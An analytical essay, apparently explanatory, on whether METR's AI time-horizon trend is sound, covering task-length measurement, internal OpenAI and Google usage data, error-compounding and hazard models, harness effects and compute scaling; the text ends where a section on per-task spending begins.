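| 3-minute task, normal stretch | 50% | 80% |
| 30-minute task, normal stretch | 20% | 50% |
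| 3-minute task, flat stretch | 50% | 57% |
| 30-minute task, flat stretch | 43% | 50% |

On the normal stretch, the second model is 30 percentage points better at both lengths. On the flat stretch it is only 7 points better, though its horizon is still ten times as long. Nguyen and Fithian count a suite as a good ruler if f rises at least as steeply as a line on which human time accounts for half the variation in difficulty. METR's suite does well overall but falls short on tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

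Time horizons are comparable if the same multiple, such as a doubling, represents the same gain wherever it occurs. Human time can predict task difficulty across the whole range without meeting this condition, for example if difficulty rises twice as fast with human time in one part of the range as in another.

Both problems are visible on a chart that plots each model's chance of success against its release date, with one line for each task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. On Nguyen and Fithian's version, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so models that improve on one improve about as much on the other. This kind of chart does not use a time horizon, but it is harder to read a growth rate from it.

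### Why ability scores reproduce METR's chart

The reanalysis also estimates each model's ability α directly. Like the ECI, this score has no natural zero or unit, so Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched the scores to match METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than the reanalysis's own horizon estimates did.

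The formulas show how this can happen. In the logistic model with a shared slope, the logarithm of the 50% horizon is α/β, which is ability in other units. With the spline, it is f⁻¹(α/β), so where f is nearly flat, a small gain in ability produces a big jump in the horizon. But a model's ability depends on its results on every task, so the logistic fit can get ability about right even if it estimates the difficulty of tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes poorly.

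METR's chart therefore seems to plot ability and label it in hours. This makes the published trend more trustworthy than the flat stretch suggests, because each doubling on the chart multiplies the odds of success on any task by about the same factor, so doublings are close to equal steps in ability. The hour values are less reliable, and for some models from the GPT-4 era, the new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

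The agreement depends on f being nearly straight outside one short stretch, and f may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. New, longer tasks could bring another flat stretch or a steep one, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks on the logistic model would not reveal it. Accurate human times are also expensive to collect for tasks that long. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000 in wages.

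### Other kinds of work

The next assumption is that gains on METR's tasks carry over to different work. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied the method to other domains. According to METR's January 2026 note, horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. The note also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

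Computer use could still be improving at the same rate as software. A 40- to 100-fold gap between their time horizons is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both doubled every 131 days, computer use would trail software by about two years.

A time horizon is harder to interpret for work in which human time barely predicts a model's success. Kwa and Cheng found a low correlation between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Matthias Mertens and colleagues used thousands of evaluations by workers in April 2026 and found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The problem also appears in software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should be a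 fair guide to an engineer's hours. METR doesn't explain this result in its note.

When the link between task length and success is weak, an analyst can still calculate a horizon, but it means very little. A weak link corresponds to a small slope β in METR's formula. If β were 0.1 instead of about 0.6, the 50% horizon would be about a million times as long as the 80% horizon, and a 10% improvement in the odds of success would multiply both by 2.6. The analyst could then report several doublings a year even if the model had hardly changed.

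AI can still improve steadily at such work. Tasks may still vary in difficulty along a single scale, but something other than human time would determine where they fall. For robotics, Nguyen and Fithian suggest looking for a better measure of difficulty than human time.

### What METR's tasks leave out

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and Transformer quotes some of the differences that the original paper acknowledged. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much judgement it requires. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake.

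METR adds in its January note that an engineer can take on the tasks without knowing a company's code or its past decisions. METR also tends to write tasks that current models fail but might manage within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well.

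Long time horizons are ambiguous because no task in the suite includes a back-and-forth with a person. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do so with no feedback at all. The data can't distinguish between the two.

A doubling is also weak evidence of how much work people can hand over. METR stresses that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. If a model needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, which METR's suite can't measure.

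Some evidence suggests that messy tasks affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness". According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, messiness held AI back more than it did people, but models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, though, so the test doesn't show whether this holds for work that calls for judgement.

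METR's update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment and colleagues tried to include such work. Besides the evaluation-design task, which every model failed, there was a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people on it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical that AI will bring rapid transformation, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the result. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because no program can check, for example, whether a research direction was a good choice.

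The update found no slowdown on checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives third-hand figures, citing a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### Naam's comparison with real research work

The strongest challenge to METR's chart comes from data on actual use. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares the chart with success rates inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He got the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

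Benchmark trends imply 80% horizons of about nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and about six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. These figures are extrapolated from the models' ECI scores at five points per doubling. The highest 80% horizon on Naam's copy of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

Part of the gap comes from whom METR timed. Its engineers are skilled but new to each task, and Naam accepts an estimate that specialists could be up to ten times faster. If the OpenAI and Google figures refer to specialists who know the code, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about 3-fold, and a 41-fold gap to about 4-fold. Naam doesn't blame METR, which had warned of such a difference. He attributes the rest of the gap to mechanical scoring, which he says steers benchmark designers towards clearly defined tasks.

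*My picture of the present in AI* suggests that the 80% benchmark figure can also err in the other direction. Its author expects the 80% horizon to depend increasingly on niche tasks that aren't central to software engineering or AI research. A model that keeps failing a few of these tasks will have a short 80% horizon no matter how good it is at ordinary programming.

### How the company data differ from METR's

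In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave monthly success rates from January to July for tasks of several lengths. A November update with the same main title extended the series to October with a revised method. Naam reports that Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but only for one period, so it can't show growth.

| | METR's January 2026 suite | OpenAI's internal data |
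|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixed set chosen by METR | Whatever researchers hand to AI agents |
| Human time | Timed attempts for 71% of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | Estimated for every task |
| Judge of success | Automatic scorer written for the task | An AI classifier (September report) |
| Unclear outcomes | None, since every run is a pass or a fail | Left out (September report) |
| Human help | None | Allowed in September's figures, not in November's |

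In the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The success rates at that length therefore describe a researcher and an agent working together, whereas METR measures the AI alone. The November figures are the better comparison with METR's because they count only tasks that agents finished on their own.

Leaving out unclear outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, since they do worst on work with no clear right answer. Even OpenAI's data may therefore include less of this work than its researchers actually do.

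The choice of tasks could distort the results in either direction. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building training and test environments, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring rose from 50% to 70% of those tasks, overall success would climb from 52% to 63% even if the models did not improve. But if researchers respond to better models by delegating harder work of the same length, the success rate understates the improvement. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating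 more high-level and longer tasks.

### Whether the gap is growing

A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about 18 months, because 33 is about five doublings and each takes 3.6 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

We can do a rough check by applying METR's success formula to OpenAI's published figures. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour range is about 2.8 hours, and the midpoint of the four-to-eight-hour range is exactly twice as long. The two success rates for each month then determine the slope and both horizons.

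| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon would need about 19 months to double. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon. METR had warned that this could happen on its own suite. Naam's conclusion about growth therefore depends heavily on his choice of the 80% level.

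The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the results at the 80% level. If success on the longer tasks had been 32% in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, more than double its March value. A slightly worse result would therefore have implied much faster growth. The 50% horizon would hardly change, at 141 minutes. Naam had OpenAI's monthly results for more task lengths, so his estimate should be steadier than this one, but an 80% horizon is always sensitive to how the curve is fitted at its short end.

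At the 50% level, the time horizon on real work grew 2.6-fold over the same seven months, still more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. A doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.8-fold growth over that period, as does OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, which iXBT reports has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The gap in level is smaller than at 80%. If METR's updated 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, it is 18 times as long as OpenAI's 133 minutes, and a tenfold difference between specialists and METR's engineers could account for most of that gap.

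Commentators have drawn more from Naam's chart than the evidence supports. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses it to answer a critic who had argued from METR's trend and the ECI that very capable AI is close. The chart is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of real work, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of progress because it covers only a few months and a changing mix of tasks.

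An agent with a short 80% horizon can still be useful for longer tasks. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and writing the instructions and checking the result takes 20 minutes. Trying the agent first saves 63 minutes on average, even if a failed attempt is worth nothing, and it saves time as long as instructions and checking take less than 83 minutes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so checking may well take more than 20 minutes.

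Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The sample is small and the researchers work for the company that sells the agents, but a nearly unanimous preference is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useful only for 16-minute tasks.

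OpenAI or Google could separate the effect of better models from the effect of a changing mix of tasks by running each new model on the same sample of past requests, with the code and data saved as they were at the time of each request. The tasks would be as messy as real work, and the results would be as comparable across models as METR's.

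## Explaining the trend by reliability over many steps

Time horizons could grow longer without models gaining any new skills. Long tasks consist of many steps, and a model that makes fewer mistakes per step gets further before a mistake ruins the task. Under simple assumptions, a steady fall in the error rate produces exponential growth in the time horizon. The same assumptions predict how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but METR's data fit that prediction less well.

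### From errors per step to length of task

Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and the model never repairs a mistake, then

chance of success = p^n

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.693 / (1 − p)

The approximation holds when errors are rare.

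| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 steps |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so an error rate that halves every four months produces a horizon that doubles every four months. Accuracy on single steps would seem to stall over the same period, going from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, with each gain half the size of the last.

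METR's horizons show how small these gains can be. If a step is one minute of human work, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes corresponds to a success rate of 99.68% per step, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes corresponds to 99.78%. The horizon grew by about half while the success rate per step rose by 0.1 percentage points. A test would need about 18,000 one-minute questions to detect that difference reliably.

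The formula doesn't explain why error rates should halve at a steady pace. It also implies that the 50% length has a limit if some errors never go away. If one step in 10,000 always fails, for example because of faulty tools, the limit is about 6,900 steps.

### An experiment on pure execution

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the same assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Long tasks look hopeless if errors compound, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that small improvements in accuracy per step compound too. It then measured how long models can keep carrying out easy steps.

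Their task requires neither planning nor outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. Because the model is given both the steps and the information it needs, any mistake is an error in execution.

Sinha and colleagues first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Qwen3-32B averaged no more than 95.5% per turn over those 15 turns, so its accuracy fell after the first. Larger models went more turns before making mistakes, and the benefit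 of size didn't seem to diminish, although the study tested at most four sizes from each model family.

Models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

Reasoning made a much larger difference than size. Another test measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. GPT-5 processed about five times as many words as Claude Sonnet 4, but its time horizon on METR's chart was only about twice that of Claude Opus 4, the larger model in the same family, so reliable execution is evidently only part of what a time horizon measures.

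### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because the model's own earlier mistakes confused it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further.

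They call this second effect self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue text, and the most plausible continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Length had almost no effect over 100 turns on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but these models still self-conditioned. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting older turns from the conversation also helped models that didn't reason.

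Self-conditioning can't explain the failures within 15 turns, because that count stops at the first mistake. It matters when a run can continue after a mistake and still succeed. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs themselves and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning.

Later experiments support parts of this picture. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task that included counting the records. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval secretly added 10 to its count, the error persisted in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, a reminder of the correct count before each message fixed the error within two steps. Errors in recognising duplicate records rose about sixfold in the second half of the task. Fatigue alone doesn't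 explain this rise, because later duplicates repeated records from further back in the conversation and were harder to recognise.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, compute a cryptographic hash in 196 dependent steps. They present its success as evidence against the p^n limit, since 99% accuracy per step would give only a 14% chance of success. On the provider where the model did best, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, which is what p^n predicts for 99.75% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, and counting them all as failures lowers the implied accuracy to 99.2%. Both figures are above 99%, so the result doesn't contradict the formula.

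Their failed runs contradict the assumption that errors are independent. Seven long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the calculation, which independent errors would almost never produce.

Errors also cluster in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, but only 3.0% of the time after a correct one. If those rates held throughout, 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. An analyst who used that average error rate in p^n would expect half of the runs to contain a mistake by step 14. The runs would not reach that point until step 23, because many of the errors occur in runs that have already gone wrong.

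The clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that hard tasks produce more errors throughout, which would create the same pattern. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Serval are stronger evidence because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, but newer models also do worse on longer chains of steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on building simulated 3D worlds in code. At 13 steps, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and one version of Claude Fable 5.1 fell to about a fifth of their scores on short tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's data-analysis failures to problems specific to long tasks. Across the models tested, the most common of these problems was early errors spreading to later steps.

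### Adding error recovery

People often make mistakes during a long task, notice them and still finish it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* represents this with three states. A run is sound, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r and fails with probability b. The share of errors that the agent repairs in time is therefore

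c = r / (r + b)

Only the remaining errors ruin the task, so when errors are rare, the 50% length becomes approximately

n₅₀ ≈ 0.693 / (q · (1 − c))

With an error rate of 1% per step, the length now depends on the share repaired:

| Share of errors repaired | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 6,931 steps |

Accuracy per step is 99% in every row, so the differences in horizon come from the share of mistakes that are repaired. Raising that share from 90% to 95% would double the horizon, even though mistakes would be just as frequent.

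Recovery from errors also affects how fast the horizon grows. The horizon depends on the product of the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired, so their rates of decline add. If each halves every eight months, the horizon doubles every four months. A trend driven by falling error rates would therefore speed up once models also began improving at repairing errors. Reasoning models might have caused such a change, since reasoning removed self-conditioning in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Confirming this would require measuring error and repair rates for successive frontier models on the same tasks.

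The available measurements suggest that agents repair few of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) used an AI judge to examine Qwen3-8B's runs on two agent benchmarks and found that the model recovered from 19% of its wrong steps. In the formula, that recovery rate lengthens the horizon by only 23%. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, about 30% of the runs that contained a mistake still succeeded.

Helping agents recover from mistakes seems to raise their success rate. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier checkpoint and try again with information from the failed attempt. Agents completed more long engineering tasks this way than with the comparison methods. They also learned from their first attempts, so the gain doesn't come from undoing mistakes alone.

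### Ord's half-life

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore used minutes of human time instead. His model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't failed so far always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of work. If T is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task, then

chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

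The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

The model has only one parameter, so it makes a strict prediction. The 80% horizon should be

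ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

times the 50% horizon for every model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 15 minutes to 59, or 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 27 minutes to 289, or 0.09. Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but the typical ratio is also too low. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original suite at about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which implies a ratio of 0.20.

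Part of the discrepancy comes from failures on very easy tasks, which flatten METR's success curves. When METR counted those failures as successes for Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2, still well below 0.32.

### The Weibull curve and a falling hazard

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds a shape parameter k:

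chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time the agent gets twice as far into a task.

If the hazard falls within a task, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. That could happen if most fatal mistakes come from misunderstanding the task at the start, or if agents get better at catching errors as they become familiar with the work. It would also mean that humans are more likely than an AI with the same 50% horizon to complete tasks longer than that horizon.

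The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for Opus 4.5. All three curves pass through the model's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, and the Weibull column uses the typical k of 0.6.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 76% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 39% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 24% | 33% |

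A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies that the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09, which would require a k of about 0.48. Yet Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for the other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise.

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data almost equally well, but they differ widely at high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data.

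### Falling hazard or mixed tasks

The hazard can seem to fall across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each one. Ord himself raised this problem in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. At longer lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the average hazard seems to fall. The combined 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

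*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that fitting the curve more precisely can't solve this problem. If METR's logistic curve is correct and the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, then constant, falling and rising hazards can all produce the same curve. The ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 therefore rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but not a separate half-life for each task.

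Running each task several times provides more information than running it once. In Zhao's model, a task of length t and difficulty Z has a success probability of e^(−Z·t^k). The chance that m runs all succeed is e^(−m·Z·t^k), the same as the chance of succeeding once on a task m^(1/k) times as long. The horizon for succeeding m times in a row is therefore shorter by a factor of m^(1/k), whatever the mix of difficulties.

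| Hazard within a task | Two runs must succeed | Four runs must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 3.2 times shorter | 10 times shorter |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2 times shorter | 4 times shorter |
| Rising (k = 2) | 1.4 times shorter | 2 times shorter |

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which the four-run horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This points to a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. In Zhao's own analysis, no AI model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. The five strongest models on the older suite showed a rising one. On the newer suite, nine of the ten strongest did too, but none of them did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. AI assistants did much of the mathematics in Zhao's paper, though the key step can be checked in one line.

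### Random slips or missing skills

The apparently rising hazard may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model never slips, but one step in 100 requires something it can't do. A task of 69 randomly chosen steps then has a 50% chance of containing no such step. A model that slips at random on 1% of its steps would also have a 50% chance of completing the task, so p^n describes both models.

Only repeated runs can distinguish random slips from missing skills. A model that slips at random will pass a 69-step task on some attempts and fail it on others, while a model with a missing skill will get the same result every time, so its four-run horizon will be as long as its single-run horizon. Repeated runs in METR's data agree more often than they would by chance, so missing skills probably matter a great deal.

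If both kinds of failure occur at constant rates, the share caused by random slips can be roughly estimated. Slips alone would make the four-run horizon four times shorter, and missing skills alone would leave it unchanged. A factor of 2.4 would mean that slightly less than half of the failures are slips. This breaks Zhao's assumption that longer tasks aren't harder per minute, which can't be tested with METR's data. Trying again or taking a majority vote can correct slips but can't supply a missing skill.

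Better experiments would hold the task constant and change only its length. Zhao suggests cutting a long task off at several points and running each version many times. If the hazard falls within tasks, agents should fail less often per minute of human work in the later portions than in the early ones. Inserting errors at random points would show how often agents repair them. Comparing the results across difficulty levels would separate the effect of self-conditioning from that of task difficulty.

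To explain the growth of the horizon over the years, researchers would have to repeat these tests on successive models. The word-adding task suits this purpose because a program can generate new examples that no model has seen in training. If the error rate per step halves as fast as METR's horizon doubles, better reliability could account for the whole trend. If the error rate falls more slowly, the rest of the growth must come from error recovery, new skills or changes outside the model.

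## Explaining the trend by tools, compute and AI-assisted research

Better software around a model can lengthen its time horizon even if the model stays the same. More training compute, more spending on each task and AI's help with research can lengthen it too. Each of these has its own limit.

### Tools and harnesses

Tools let a model replace steps it often gets wrong with steps that rarely fail. With code execution, a model can write a short program to add a thousand numbers instead of adding them one by one in text. Search lets it look up facts instead of recalling them. External memory, such as a file of notes, keeps earlier results available when the conversation grows long. Context management shortens the conversation, for example by replacing old messages with a summary (known as compaction). Tools also help models fix mistakes, because a program crash reveals an error the model might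 otherwise have missed.

Suppose tools take over a share f of a task's steps and never fail, while the remaining steps are as error-prone as before. In the step model from the previous section, the 50% length then grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Tools that handle half the steps double the horizon, and tools that handle 90% of them multiply it by ten. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. But each tool provides this gain only once. After that, errors in the remaining steps limit the horizon, so tools can sustain a trend only if developers keep adding new ones or models keep getting better at using them.

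The clearest example of such a jump is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments that come without instructions. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives same-day results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000.

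More reasoning doesn't explain the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Where Astra found a solution in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) in the adapter, probably because it didn't have to work out the same rules again.

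An earlier model benefited in the same way. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and used compaction. Both comparisons hold the model constant, so they are good evidence that a harness can change a score. However, they compare two kinds of memory and don't test the effect of adding tools. ARC-AGI-3 also depends heavily on remembering what earlier moves did, so the effect on METR's software tasks could be much smaller.

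Mixing harnesses can make a tooling gain look like progress in the model. The Next Web points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, eight times Sol's score, and the adapter then raised Astra's score by a factor of 1.6, to 99.9%.

METR could rerun older models with its newest harness to find out how much tools have contributed to the time-horizon trend. An equal gain for every model wouldn't change the slope. If only recent models gained, part of the trend would come from models learning to use tools, and that part couldn't sensibly be credited to either the tools or the models alone.

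### Splitting the trend between compute and algorithms

Developers have used more computing power to train each generation of models, and better algorithms have let them get more out of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They assume that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, so that

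horizon growth = γ · (compute growth + algorithmic growth)

where all three are continuous growth rates. They estimate γ at about 0.45 from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Doubling effective compute therefore lengthens the horizon by 37%, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. A straight line on logarithmic axes fits the two families well, but most of their horizons are inferences from other benchmarks, and the largest models fall somewhat below the line.

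Whitfill and colleagues then calculate algorithmic growth as whatever compute doesn't explain. It comes to 1.27 a year in natural logarithms, or about 3.5x, with a 95% interval from roughly 2x to 37x. Tadepalli combines this with training compute that grows 4.5x a year:

algorithmic share = 1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46

The interval for algorithmic growth corresponds to a share between 0.31 and 0.71. Tadepalli checks this against a separate analysis of benchmark scores, which gives 0.52.

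The "algorithmic" share is a remainder, so it includes everything except training compute, such as better data and better tools. It also depends on γ, and would fall to about 0.28 if γ were 0.6. It depends on the period as well. The 0.46 figure is for a trend that doubled about every seven months. With a doubling time of 131 days and the same growth in compute, the share would be about 0.65. Tadepalli applies 0.46 to the faster trend, though his range includes 0.65.

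Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so it would be wrong to conclude that nearly half of the growth would continue if compute stopped growing. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth of algorithmic efficiency depends entirely on how fast compute for experiments grows. Horizon growth is therefore proportional to the growth of total research compute, and halving compute growth halves horizon growth. When they add human researchers to the model and let staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45%.

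### When compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay is longer for longer tasks because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the returns to compute also diminish, and there are hints of this in the largest open models, the delay for even a one-week horizon would grow from two years to seven.

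The forecast's baseline uses the seven-month doubling time, but recent models have improved faster than that, so the gap between the two dates is more informative than either date. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect, because companies short of compute would invest more in algorithms. The forecast also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute.

For now, the leading companies can grow faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If that difference in growth rates continued, two companies starting with a 20% share would have about 40% after two and a half years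 and 80% within five.

After that, their compute couldn't grow faster than the world's. If the proportional rule holds, a slowdown from fourfold to threefold growth would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 165, and twofold growth would lengthen it to 262. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion, to keep the fourfold pace. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Progress would continue, since even constant spending would add chips for years, and the chips would improve.

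### Spending on each task

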